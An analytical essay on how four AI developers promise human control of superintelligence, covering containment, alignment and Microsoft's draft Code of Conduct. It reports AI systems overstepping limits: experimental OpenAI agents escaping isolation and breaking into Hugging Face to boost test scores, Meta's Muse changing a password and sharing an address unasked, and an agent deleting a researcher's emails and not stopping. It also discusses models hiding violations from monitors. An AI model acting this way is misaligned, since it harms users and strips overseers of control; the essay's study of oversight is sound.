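# How Microsoft, Meta, Safe Superintelligence Inc. and OpenAI promise human control of superintelligence

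## The four companies and the different meanings of human control

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human performance on most or all intellectual tasks. Microsoft, Meta, Safe Superintelligence Inc. and OpenAI all say that they are building it and that people will stay in control of it, but they mean different things by control. Microsoft promises to limit the subjects its systems work on and how much they act on their own. Meta promises that individual users will direct their own systems. Safe Superintelligence Inc., by far the smallest of the four, promises to shield its safety work from commercial pressure. OpenAI promises to release its systems in stages, with testing and oversight along the way.

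### AGI and superintelligence

The idea is older than any of these companies. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist* traces it to a paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Companies now usually describe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most valuable work, as a milestone on the way to superintelligence.

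Writers define AGI and superintelligence differently. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), described AGI as AI that can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond that. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, set a lower bar for AGI, which has to equal an individual human at most cognitive tasks, and a higher one for superintelligence, which might be wiser than all of humanity combined. Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025) used "superintelligence" for systems that do tasks "as well as or even better than humans", a definition that includes any AGI.

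Suleyman has also described superintelligence in a way that rules out human control. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports that in a podcast interview he described it as a system that can improve itself, set its own objectives and operate independently of human control, and called this "the anti-goal". Under that definition, a promise to keep superintelligence under human control contradicts itself. All four companies' promises depend on a definition that leaves open whether people can control the system, as the definition by capability, far beyond humans at most or all intellectual work, does.

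No agreed test exists for AGI or for superintelligence. One early candidate was the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in a typed conversation. Suleyman thinks that AI systems have in effect passed it, with hardly anyone noticing. Under the October 2025 terms of their contract, Microsoft and OpenAI were to rely on an independent expert panel, rather than a measurement, to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s vision for Humanist superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) called AGI an "often ambiguous term". Ali Farhadi, who heads Microsoft's superintelligence team, said "I don't understand what that means" when the reporter for GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) asked him about AGI.

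Stronger systems have not made this easier. Goldman and Kahn wrote in November 2025 that superintelligence was for the moment better marketing than science. That is harder to say a year later. In late 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, a rival developer, said he believed he had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, with the help of an unreleased version of the company's Claude model. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’* noted that the proof still lacked a human-readable explanation and wider academic acceptance. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, nevertheless took the claim as a turning point. In a post covered by The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control*, he argued that the remaining obstacles to AI surpassing people have more to do with specialised knowledge, experimentation and practical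 implementation than with raw intelligence. Even if the proof holds up, it wouldn't settle whether superintelligence has nearly arrived, because the answer could depend on whether the term means raw intelligence alone or also includes abilities such as running a laboratory.

### The four projects

OpenAI, founded in 2015, devotes the whole company to the project. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that OpenAI already knows how to build AGI and is beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. Goldman and Kahn pointed out in 2025, however, that OpenAI had not yet released a model that achieved AGI.

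Ilya Sutskever, the best-known founder of Safe Superintelligence Inc., was OpenAI's chief scientist and led an effort there to keep a future superintelligence controllable. He co-founded the new company in June 2024, according to Akshita Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, and is now its chief executive. The company and its superintelligence project are even more closely identified than at OpenAI, which also has ChatGPT and a large business around it. Safe Superintelligence describes itself on its website as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

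Meta Superintelligence Labs is a division of a much larger company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created it with a memo to staff on 30 June 2025. The memo, which Fortune (2025) obtained, moved Meta's existing teams for foundation models, AI products and long-term research into the new division, and added a new lab to work on the next generation of models. Wang, who until then ran the data-labelling company Scale AI, became Meta's first chief AI officer and the division's leader. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined to lead it with him and to take charge of AI products. Wang was still chief AI officer in October 2026. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reported that Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

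Microsoft was the last of the four companies to start a superintelligence effort because its deal with OpenAI had kept it from pursuing AGI on its own. That restriction was in place when Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI unit. The two companies revised the deal in October 2025, and on 6 November Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, a group within Microsoft AI, the division he leads.

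In March 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave other executives responsibility for the Copilot assistant so that Suleyman could concentrate on superintelligence. The same month Microsoft hired Farhadi, previously head of the Allen Institute for AI, to work under Suleyman, as Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence* reported. By August GeekWire was describing Farhadi as the head of the superintelligence team. Suleyman, who wrote the promise, leads Microsoft AI and reports to Nadella.

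### Containment and alignment

The companies often use two terms when they discuss control, and the two are easy to confuse. One refers to limiting what an AI can do, and the other to building it so that it does what people intend even without those limits. A family leaving a house-sitter in their home for a month can take both approaches. They can lock the study and take the car keys and bank cards with them, which works whatever the sitter is like. They can also choose someone who will care about the house and tell him carefully what they want, so that he would stay out of the study even if they forgot to lock it.

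Containment limits what an AI system can do and reach, whatever it is disposed to do, much as locks limit a house sitter. Alignment makes the system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value, which is like finding and instructing a good sitter. Most families would want some of each. Locks can also prevent useful work, such as watering the plants in a locked study.

On 7 January 2026 Suleyman argued in a post on X that the AI industry had taken containment and alignment in the wrong order. NDTV Profit summarised his distinction, describing containment as the ability to set boundaries on a system, restrict its agency and enforce constraints, and alignment as getting it to reflect human values and act in humanity's interests. "You can't steer something you can't control," Suleyman wrote, and he described alignment without enforceable limits as "asking nicely".

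The argument for putting enforceable limits first rests mainly on Singh's point that tests can reveal failures but can't prove that no serious failure remains. Even a developer who has worked hard on a model's goals therefore can't be sure that the work succeeded. If those goals are the only safeguard against some harm and they turn out to be wrong, nobody can step in. Enforceable limits let people step in even if they have misjudged the model.

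Putting limits before alignment seems right for a system of ordinary abilities, but it assumes that the limits hold. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, experimental OpenAI models got around the restrictions meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack an outside organisation. Two months before his post, Suleyman had written that he had met no one with a reassuring answer on how to guarantee safety, and that people would have to contain and align a self-improving system "constantly, in perpetuity". If a system is clever enough to get past any boundary, people's safety depends on its goals, and having worked on limits first won't help them much. So the case for limits first is probably stronger for today's systems than for the superintelligence that Suleyman was worried about. He has since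 called safety and alignment "the only thing that matters", according to TechRadar.

### Five questions to ask of a promise

Human control is people's ability to direct, limit, correct and stop an AI system. Containment and alignment describe the system, while human control also concerns the people, and much depends on which people have it. Five questions help to distinguish the companies' promises.

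1. Who directs the system? It could be the developer, a business customer, a government or each person who uses it. Meta's promise is mostly an answer to this question.

2. What is the system barred from doing, or unable to do? A model with instructions never to send malicious software is barred from sending it. A model with no network connection is unable to, at least until it finds one. Microsoft's promise sits mainly here.

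3. Who can stop or correct it? Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, commits its models to accepting human intervention and shutdown. One would still want to know who holds the switch, and whether that person would find out in time that something had gone wrong.

4. What must the company show before it builds or releases the system? Building and releasing need separate answers, because a system can do damage before any customer touches it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were experimental ones under internal evaluation. OpenAI's promise of staged release bears on this question, and so does Safe Superintelligence's plan to keep safety ahead of capabilities.

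5. Who outside the company can check? Suleyman's essay raises a version of this, asking how certain anyone can be of not losing control and "who makes that assessment?" He welcomes oversight there but names nobody to do it.

A company can answer one of these questions well and leave the rest open. For example, suppose an assistant does whatever its user says and nobody else can switch it off. Its user, a landlord, tells it to get a tenant out by the end of the month. It writes to her forty times a day, complains about her to her employer and cancels her electricity. The first question has a clear answer, because a human is directing the assistant and it is following his wishes closely. But nothing bars the assistant from harassment, and neither the tenant nor the company that built it can stop it. It is also unknown whether the company tested for such behavior before release, or whether anyone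 outside the company checked.

A promise of control can serve both safety and business, because a choice that lowers a risk may also save the company money or set it apart from its rivals. Microsoft, for example, prefers AI that specialises in one domain. Suleyman's stated reason is that such systems are easier to contain and align. Farhadi told GeekWire that, for business customers, choosing a narrower model is "just a no-brainer" if it does the work as well or better at a fraction of the cost. Nadella's memo of March 2026, quoted in The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*, tied the superintelligence work to cutting costs and meeting enterprises' needs. All of these reasons can be sincere. Goldman and Kahn read Microsoft's word "humanist" as a deliberate effort to contrast the company with OpenAI and Meta, but this is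 an inference about motive and needs more support than a quotation does.

OpenAI's delayed stock-market listing raises the same difficulty. In September 2026 Altman said that the company would not go public that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment", and Business Standard's *No IPO in 2026, firm to prioritise safety* (2026) connected the delay with OpenAI's work on safety concerns. Outsiders have to rely largely on Altman's word for how much safety affected the timing.

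## Microsoft: control through limits on domain and autonomy

Microsoft's promise comes from Suleyman's essay of November 2025. He argues, roughly, that nobody can yet guarantee control of a general system that keeps improving itself, and that systems built for one domain, such as medicine, are easier to contain and align. He concludes that Microsoft should build domain-specific systems and restrict how much they do on their own. He calls the result humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI systems that stay limited, remain subordinate to people and "tend towards the domain specific".

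### The case for narrow systems

Suleyman worries about a system with an open-ended ability to learn how to learn, which would keep improving until it was far beyond people at every activity. Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to work endlessly to contain and align it, while "crazy garage tinkerers" and people who meant harm built systems of their own. Because he sees no guarantee of safety, he wants developers to consider routes away from superintelligence as well as towards it, or "an altogether alternative form of it".

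It is hard to dispute that no guarantee exists, but nobody can guarantee that a medical AI is safe either. If the lack of a guarantee were enough to rule out a general system, it would rule out the medical one too. To justify favoring narrow systems, Suleyman needs to show that they are safer by enough to matter. He makes that comparison in a single sentence, saying that a series of domain-specific superintelligences poses "less severe alignment or containment challenges", but he doesn't explain why.

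He could have given some fairly good reasons. A system that only reads X-rays has few ways to do harm. Testers can try a large share of the situations it will meet. Odd behaviour, such as opening a network connection, also stands out because reading X-rays doesn't require it. These reasons are probably enough for a system that really is narrow.

A model limited to one domain can still do harm, so the choice of domain seems to matter at least as much as the number of domains. In November 2026 Microsoft launched MAI Cyber 2 Flash, a security model. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*, the company claims that it outscores OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in one security test and costs less than a fiftieth as much per task. Cybersecurity is a single domain, like medicine, but skill at finding weaknesses in software also let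 OpenAI's experimental models break into Hugging Face. Microsoft at first limited access to its new vulnerability-finding model to a small group of customers, which suggests that the company doesn't consider specialisation a sufficient safeguard.

Suleyman also concedes that Microsoft's limits on itself wouldn't bind anyone else. He describes a collective action problem in which less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely than safer ones. He proposes that companies and governments coordinate, and he intends the essay to start that conversation.

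### Whether a narrow system stays narrow

"Domain specific" can mean that a system has no skills outside its field, or that it has many but its developer has instructed it not to use them. Suppose a hospital buys two assistants for its kidney clinic. The developer of one trained it only on scans and blood results, so it can't write a convincing fake email from the hospital's bank if a member of staff asks for one. The other is a general language model with instructions to discuss only kidney disease. It is able to write the email, and only its instructions and perhaps a filter prevent it from doing so.

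Then the hospital connects both assistants to its booking and email systems so that they can arrange follow-up appointments. This gives the general model, but not the scan reader, a way to use skills that the hospital never wanted. The general model's safety now depends on whether it follows its instructions and whether the hospital's filters work. Those are the ordinary problems of alignment and containment, which a narrow domain was supposed to make less severe.

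Microsoft seems to be building both kinds of model. Its transcription model is close to the scan reader. But GeekWire described Farhadi's team as building its own frontier models and tuning them for particular industries, which is closer to the general model with a speciality. Tuning does make a model somewhat less broad. The Indian Express pointed out that a model optimised for everyday coding won't be as good at advanced mathematics or scientific research. But such a model may still be good at writing fake emails.

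Narrow systems can also be combined into a broad one. Suleyman imagines "a more focused series of domain specific superintelligences", and a program that passed each part of a problem to the right specialist could do a great deal of intellectual work. Testing the specialists one at a time wouldn't reveal what they could do together.

The essay's first example of humanist superintelligence is hard to reconcile with a domain limit. Suleyman wants an AI companion for everyone who would like one. It would help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, and it would tutor students alongside their teachers. His other two examples, medicine and clean energy, are fields, but a companion would deal with whatever comes up in its user's life, which could range from a tenancy dispute to a child's fractions.

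Microsoft promises two separate limits, one on domain and one on autonomy. The companion can reasonably be defended on the grounds that it may talk about anything but do very little without permission. This defence gives up the limit on domain, so control of Microsoft's most widely used products has to depend almost entirely on the limit on autonomy.

Suleyman was a little more specific about autonomy in an interview with the news site Semafor, which *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first* summarised. He said that humanist superintelligence can't have total autonomy, the capacity to improve itself or the ability to set its own goals. A ban on total autonomy rules out very little, since almost any system is under someone's control at some point. The ban on setting goals is stronger, although any useful agent has to choose smaller goals along the way. If a clinic tells an agent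 to shorten the waiting list, for example, the agent might decide to look for cancelled appointments.

Self-improvement is the hardest of these to define. Suppose Microsoft's engineers use one of its coding models to write the software that trains the next model, and check a little less of the code each year. There would be no particular moment when the model began to improve itself. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company's policy for assessing its most advanced models, Microsoft tracks risks including "advanced autonomy", which it defines as a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research and development. Tracking this ability is a weaker commitment than ruling it out, but the ability is easier to test for than self-improvement.

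### The medical evidence

Suleyman cites MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft AI, as evidence that narrow systems can be good enough. He wrote that it reached 85 per cent on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors "max out" at about 20 per cent and need to order many more expensive tests.

The underlying paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), turned 304 of the journal's cases into an interactive test. A doctor or an AI system first sees a short summary of the patient, then chooses which questions to ask, which examinations to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and gives out a finding only on request. Every visit and medical test has an estimated price, so the researchers could compare cost as well as accuracy.

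MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is software that runs on top of an existing language model. It has the model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another, choose tests and track the cost. It performed best with o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (average) | 20% | about $3,000 |
| o3 alone | 79% | about $7,900 |
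| MAI-DxO with o3, economical setting | 80% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | about $7,200 |

These figures don't quite match the essay. The doctors' 20 per cent was an average, not the point where they "max out". The version of MAI-DxO that reached 85 per cent spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors did, while the version that saved money reached 80 per cent. Suleyman combines the higher score with the lower cost, though 80 per cent is impressive on its own.

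The 21 doctors, all generalists from the United States and Britain, also worked under unusual conditions. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other reference material. In ordinary practice, a generalist who met one of these patients would look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The researchers acknowledged that the test doesn't show how MAI-DxO would do with everyday complaints, because the journal chooses cases that are hard. It also doesn't show how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there, because none of the patients was healthy.

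The result is weak evidence about control. The researchers measured accuracy and cost, but didn't test whether the system would accept an interruption or stay within its job. It had little chance to misbehave anyway, because it could only question the Gatekeeper and order imaginary tests. The result does help Suleyman's case in one way, because a specialised arrangement did better than the model by itself. If specialising made AI much less useful, companies would be under constant pressure to stop doing it.

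But most of the performance came from the general model. By itself, o3 scored 79 per cent, and the medical layer added six or seven points in its most accurate setting. Across models from several developers, the layer added an average of 11 points. So Suleyman's leading example of a domain-specific superintelligence is a general-purpose model with a medical layer added, and removing that layer would leave the general model.

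### The draft Code of Conduct

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* sets out Microsoft's promise in detail. The company opened the draft to public consultation on 14 September 2026. It covers the MAI models, which Microsoft AI builds itself. The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models* put its length at 15,000 words and described it as a kind of constitution for those models.

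Microsoft had not used the Code to train any of the models it offered in September 2026, so the behaviour of those models is not evidence of whether the Code works. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) pointed out two more limits. Microsoft calls the Code a "north star" and doesn't guarantee that present models live up to it. The Code also excludes models from other developers that Microsoft merely uses or hosts, so it could cover one feature of a Microsoft product but not another.

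The Code ranks its own rules first, then the operator's policies, then the user's wishes. An operator is an organisation or person that builds a product on an MAI model, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), operators and users can customise a model's behaviour but can't override two groups of rules, the Absolute Constraints and the Human Control Requirements.

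The Absolute Constraints bar a model from helping anyone with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, the making of other weapons, offensive cyber operations or large-scale manipulation. They also bar help with child sexual abuse material, malicious deepfakes, mass surveillance of civilians, violence, terrorism or persecution. According to Origo's *A Microsoft meghúzta a vörös vonalat* (2026), Microsoft also rules out erotic and romantic role play. Outside these bans, a model has to weigh the risk of enabling harm against the drawbacks of refusing a legitimate request.

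The Absolute Constraints limit use without confining any model to a domain, so a model could comply with all of them and still discuss every subject from tax law to astronomy. It is also unclear how absolute they will be. Microsoft allows authorised defensive security work, including building and testing a sample attack to prove that a weakness exists. It also acknowledges that some authorised organisations in areas such as national security and public safety may need capabilities that ordinary configuration doesn't offer. Whether those capabilities would stay within the constraints matters a great deal, because such organisations might have the strongest reasons to want an exception.

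The Human Control Requirements turn the limit on autonomy into rules that somebody could test:

- A model must accept people's attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down.
- It must stay within the scope it has authority for, and must not set goals of its own, give itself more access or get around restrictions in its environment.
- It must not hide records of its actions from human auditors.
- Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping point, and the model may not continue or restart after that without fresh permission.

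A model with access to other systems should also use only the access its task requires. Hennis adds that it should show people any lasting change before making it.

If a model can complete a task only by breaking the Code in a meaningful way, it must fail the task. Hindustan Times' *‘Never resist correction, shutdown'*, a news report based on Suleyman's interview with Reuters, says that a model must count any violation as a failure. The Straits Times connected this rule with the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were looking for material that would raise their scores on a test.

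The rule might help because developers train models partly by rewarding success at tasks. If the reward depends only on finishing, a model can learn to bypass security restrictions that get in the way. If breaking a rule cancels the reward, the model gains nothing by bypassing them. However, this works only when the trainers notice the violation. A model that bypasses a restriction undetected is still rewarded, so it learns to hide its violations. The rule about failing tasks therefore depends heavily on the rule about hiding nothing.

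### When a user's instruction conflicts with the Code

InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a test scenario from the Code in which a model has to stop a file transfer partway through. A more detailed version of such a case shows how the rules would work together.

Suppose an accounting firm is using an MAI model to move client files to a new server. The firm is the operator, and its policy lets the model move files until six o'clock. Dana, an employee, tells the model to finish the whole job that evening and not to stop for anybody. At half past five, when the model has moved 6,000 of 10,000 files, the firm's IT manager notices that the new server has the wrong privacy settings and orders the model to stop.

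The model should not follow Dana's instruction, because a user ranks below the operator and the Code, and no user can switch off the requirement to accept interruption. So the model stops, and the task fails. In Microsoft's scenario, the model should not reverse completed actions on its own initiative, so it should not move the 6,000 files back. That would be a new job nobody has asked for. Presumably the model should report which files it has moved and wait.

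The firm's client files are now split between two servers, one with the wrong settings, but the model has behaved correctly. A model with more freedom might have left the servers tidier. But it would also decide for itself what an order to stop means, and people would find it much harder to rely on when the order mattered. Suleyman openly accepts this kind of drawback. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'* quotes him as writing, "We'll happily trade some autonomy for control."

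If the order to stop had come from text in one of the client files, the model should have carried on. Under the Code, files, web pages and messages from other AI systems have no authority by default. This guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. The case is harder if Dana herself tells the model to stop but the firm's policy requires it to finish. The ban on resisting interruption seems to mean that the model should stop, but the Code's ranking of instructions seems to put the firm's policy first.

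### Readable reasoning and imitated consciousness

To catch violations, auditors need to be able to follow what a model is doing. InfoCom reports that Microsoft commits to not letting models communicate in ways that humans cannot plainly understand, so that researchers or automated monitors can follow how a model operates. This applies to messages between AI systems and to a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers.

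Readable reasoning is useful, but it may not be true. Microsoft made much the same point two months later, when it launched a programme with more than 40 organisations to develop common standards for AI transparency. In its announcement, Microsoft (2026) said that existing controls can monitor much of the activity around a model but can't show what happens inside it or independently verify its account of its own behaviour. The company had a reason to stress the problem because it was promoting a remedy, but the problem applies to its own models too. A ban on hiding things from auditors is difficult to enforce if the auditors have to rely on the model's own account.

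The Code also forbids models to claim consciousness, feelings or legal personhood. Microsoft's reason, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, is that training systems to imitate consciousness "increases the challenge of containment, control, and alignment". Suleyman has argued publicly with Anthropic about this subject.

The link to control is plausible, because people who believe that a model suffers may hesitate to switch it off, and a model that has learned to talk as though it had interests might start to protect them. But Microsoft goes further than this reasoning requires. It grants that the science of AI consciousness is far from settled, yet the Code, as Origo reports it, states that AI isn't conscious. A company can train a model to make no claims about its inner life without knowing whether the model is conscious, but training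 it to say it isn't doesn't settle the question.

### The evaluations and the consultation

Microsoft is also building a set of tests called Humanist AI Evaluations. The first version covers 15 behaviours, from transparency to supporting people's ability to decide for themselves. Testers break each behaviour into smaller features that they can find and score in an answer. Besides the file transfer, InfoCom lists a scenario in which a user wants an emotional bond with the model, which should be clear that it is artificial. In another, a user wants the model to make a serious personal decision for them, and it should decline. Other scenarios test for false reassurance and unsupported claims about cause and effect.

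The tests suit a chatbot better than an agent with access to other systems. The published examples are synthetic conversations, which Microsoft produced with one of its own models, MAI-Thinking-1. A model can give the right answers in a conversation about stopping a file transfer and act differently when it has real files and a deadline. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had access to a working computer system, and a written conversation would probably not have revealed what they would do with it. Microsoft plans to extend the tests as its models develop. It also promises that testers will try to provoke bad behaviour and that there will be reviews before and after release. It admits that the 15 behaviours can conflict and that nobody has settled how to measure human wellbeing.

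Before publishing the draft, Microsoft consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups with members of the public. The consultation on the draft was to run for six weeks, until late October 2026. Some of the company's questions were central to its promise of human control. It asked how to fix the right values more firmly in a model, where the Code's wording was too loose to evaluate, and how the rules should work when many AI systems deal with one another. The last question matters because the Hugging Face attack involved a swarm of agents.

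Microsoft said it would publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide model development from 2027. Suleyman told Reuters that the company would train its models on the Code after the consultation. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published the revised version yet, so the September draft is the only one available to assess. The company also doesn't seem to have reported what feedback it received or what it will change.

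### General-purpose models and the pledge to stop

Microsoft has released specialised models since the essay, but also a general one. In September 2026 its website listed separate models for transcription, speech, images and code, which fits the idea of specialised systems. It also listed MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI describes as built for "the complex problems that matter most", without limiting those problems to a field. This model is general in any ordinary sense, because the company advertises its results on a software-engineering test and also used it to write the Code's sample conversations about emotional attachment and personal decisions.

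In November, alongside its new coding and security models, Microsoft confirmed that it was working on a general-purpose language model meant to compete with the most capable available. Its revised contract with OpenAI had removed an earlier ban on such work. The Straits Times reported that Suleyman wants Microsoft to be among the companies releasing state-of-the-art models by 2027.

The wording of the promise has shifted in the same direction. In November 2025 Suleyman wrote of systems "optimized for specific domains". The draft Code of September 2026 "rejects the race to produce an all-purpose superintelligence that could evade these safeguards". Read literally, this leaves room for an all-purpose superintelligence that couldn't evade them. Microsoft adds that it will build something useful and safe "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy or capability". A willingness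 to compromise if necessary is a looser commitment than a plan to build specialised systems from the start. Meanwhile, the limit on autonomy has become much more detailed. This doesn't prove that Microsoft has abandoned the domain limit, but its promise of control now rests mostly on the limit on autonomy.

Suleyman has also pledged to abandon any system that might "run away from us". Origo similarly describes Microsoft as refusing to keep developing a technology that doesn't stay under human direction. Taken literally, this is a strong promise, because it covers any system that could escape control, even if escape is unlikely. By Suleyman's own account, nobody can rule out that a general, self-improving system would escape, so the pledge should already forbid Microsoft from building one.

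For less extreme systems, somebody has to judge when the danger is real. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* helps with that judgment by listing "loss of control" among the risks the company tracks. It defines the term as a model's ability to undermine human control so that, "when deployed", people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The words "when deployed" do not clearly cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests. The definition also includes models that undermine control by deception, and models that are good at deception are the most likely to pass an assessment.

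There is no public sign that Microsoft has ever given up a system for this reason, so nobody knows how the company would act if a promising and expensive model began to look dangerous. Stopping may also become harder, because in November Microsoft began offering customers licences to its models' weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves, so they could adapt the models to their businesses. Adapting a model can weaken behaviour that its developer trained into it, including not resisting shutdown. Microsoft may keep some control through the licence terms, but its decision to stop developing a model would not switch off copies that customers run themselves.

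## Meta: control through direction by individual users

Meta promises control to individual users, whose wishes Microsoft's draft Code of Conduct ranks last. Zuckerberg set out the promise in a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July 2025, a month after he created Meta Superintelligence Labs. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that everyone should have one of their own, to direct "towards what they value in their own lives".

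### The letter of July 2025

Zuckerberg said Meta had begun to see its AI systems slowly improving themselves, which he took as evidence that superintelligence was near. He thought it was still an open question what people would direct it towards. According to him, unnamed others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". Meta would instead give it to individuals, who would use it to make things, have adventures or be better friends.

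Individual users who direct their own superintelligence can still automate other people's jobs. If a million shop owners each tell a personal superintelligence to do their accounts, bookkeepers lose their jobs much as they would if one company decided to automate bookkeeping.

Zuckerberg made clear in the letter who should direct a superintelligent system, but wrote nothing about who could stop one. His only comments on what Meta must show before a release were that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", which he didn't specify, and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about what it made open source.

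Zuckerberg's letter was only about 600 words long, and Meta has published much more since. In April 2026 it revised its policy on catastrophic risks. In August Zuckerberg expanded the letter into a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which redefined alignment as ensuring that agents "share a person's goals and values, not our company's". He complained that most developers use alignment to enforce their own values, and gave the example of a model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents because it objected to standardised testing. Most people would probably agree that the user should decide in that case. When a user wants something that would hurt other people, Zuckerberg says that there are "important legal and safety boundaries", and in practice Meta sets many of them.

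### What the user directs and what Meta keeps

Meta released its first personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Muse is an app that can shop, book travel, send emails and make payments for its user. Its name is easily confused with those of Meta's models, such as Muse Spark.

Users give Muse its aims, but Meta trains the model behind it, sets its default behavior and runs the computers it works on. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026), each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that also holds the user's data. Zuckerberg, whose company sells AI glasses, predicted in the 2025 letter that glasses that see and hear what their wearer does would become people's main computing devices. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*, a commentary on his later essay, objected that "access is not power",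 because an agent supplied by a huge platform doesn't give a person control over AI.

Zuckerberg has promised a private mode in which even Meta can't see a user's information. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) noted that Meta's policies for its existing assistant, Meta AI, allow it to train on nearly every interaction, though the company had recently added an incognito mode. Users would also need protection from outsiders. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* describes a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including its emails and files. An outside researcher reported the flaw to Meta after finding it, which an ordinary user could not have found or fixed.

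Sometimes the agent doesn't follow directions. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* reports that in tests Muse changed a user's password without permission and occasionally disobeyed Meta's employees. After the release, it gave a user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace without permission. The article describes only a few such problems among millions of users.

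In February 2026 a different agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, the Meta safety researcher who was directing it. Yue knew far more about AI than most users do, but she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using. Muse runs on Meta's machines, so a user in her position couldn't reach the computer and would depend on whatever stop button Meta had provided.

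Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta is also training its newer models to be more persistent, so that they try other approaches when they run into difficulty. Meta designed them to check with users before important actions, and it recommends human confirmation before irreversible ones. These checks should help, but a persistent agent still has to distinguish obstacles its user wants it to get around, such as a broken web form, from limits somebody set on purpose, such as a spending limit.

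### When the user's goal and Meta's interest differ

Suppose Tomás moves to a new city for work and feels lonely. He tells his agent, "Every evening, help me keep up with my friends back home." On Thursday at eight, the agent could do any of these:

- It could give him a two-minute summary of his friends' news and offer to draft a message to one of them. This is what he asked for.
- It could mention that the climbing gym near his flat has a beginners' night starting at half past. This might be better for him in the long run, because he would meet people he could see every week.
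- It could show him his friends' latest videos on Instagram, with strangers' videos mixed in, and he might still be watching at ten. Meta sells advertising on Instagram, so it would gain from those two hours.

The first and third both fit Tomás's instruction well enough that he might not notice the agent had chosen between them. He would be directing the agent in either case, but Meta's training and default settings would have determined how he spent the evening.

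Zuckerberg defines alignment as helping each person achieve "their goals, not ours", which counts against the Instagram videos. He also argues that people will abandon agents that work against them. Subscriptions give Meta another reason to please its users. The more capable versions of Muse cost $20 or $100 a month, according to *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026). But Zuckerberg also wants free versions to reach billions of people, and Meta has to pay for those somehow. His essay never mentions advertising, as the marketing news site PPC Land pointed out. None of this is evidence that Muse steers people towards Meta's feeds, but Tomás would have trouble telling if it did.

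The climbing gym isn't obviously the right answer either, because an agent that kept replacing what Tomás wanted with what was good for him would be directing him. The two-minute summary seems to fit Meta's promise better, since it follows his choice even if that choice isn't the best one. Following his choice is a reasonable way to treat an adult, as long as Meta doesn't quietly make the choice for him.

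### The case for giving everyone a superintelligence

Zuckerberg's best argument is that people disagree about what matters, so no single superintelligence could be aligned with all of them, and whoever chose its values would have power over everyone else. He would rather have many systems, serving different people and businesses, that compete and keep one another in check. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, trials would be fairer than they are now.

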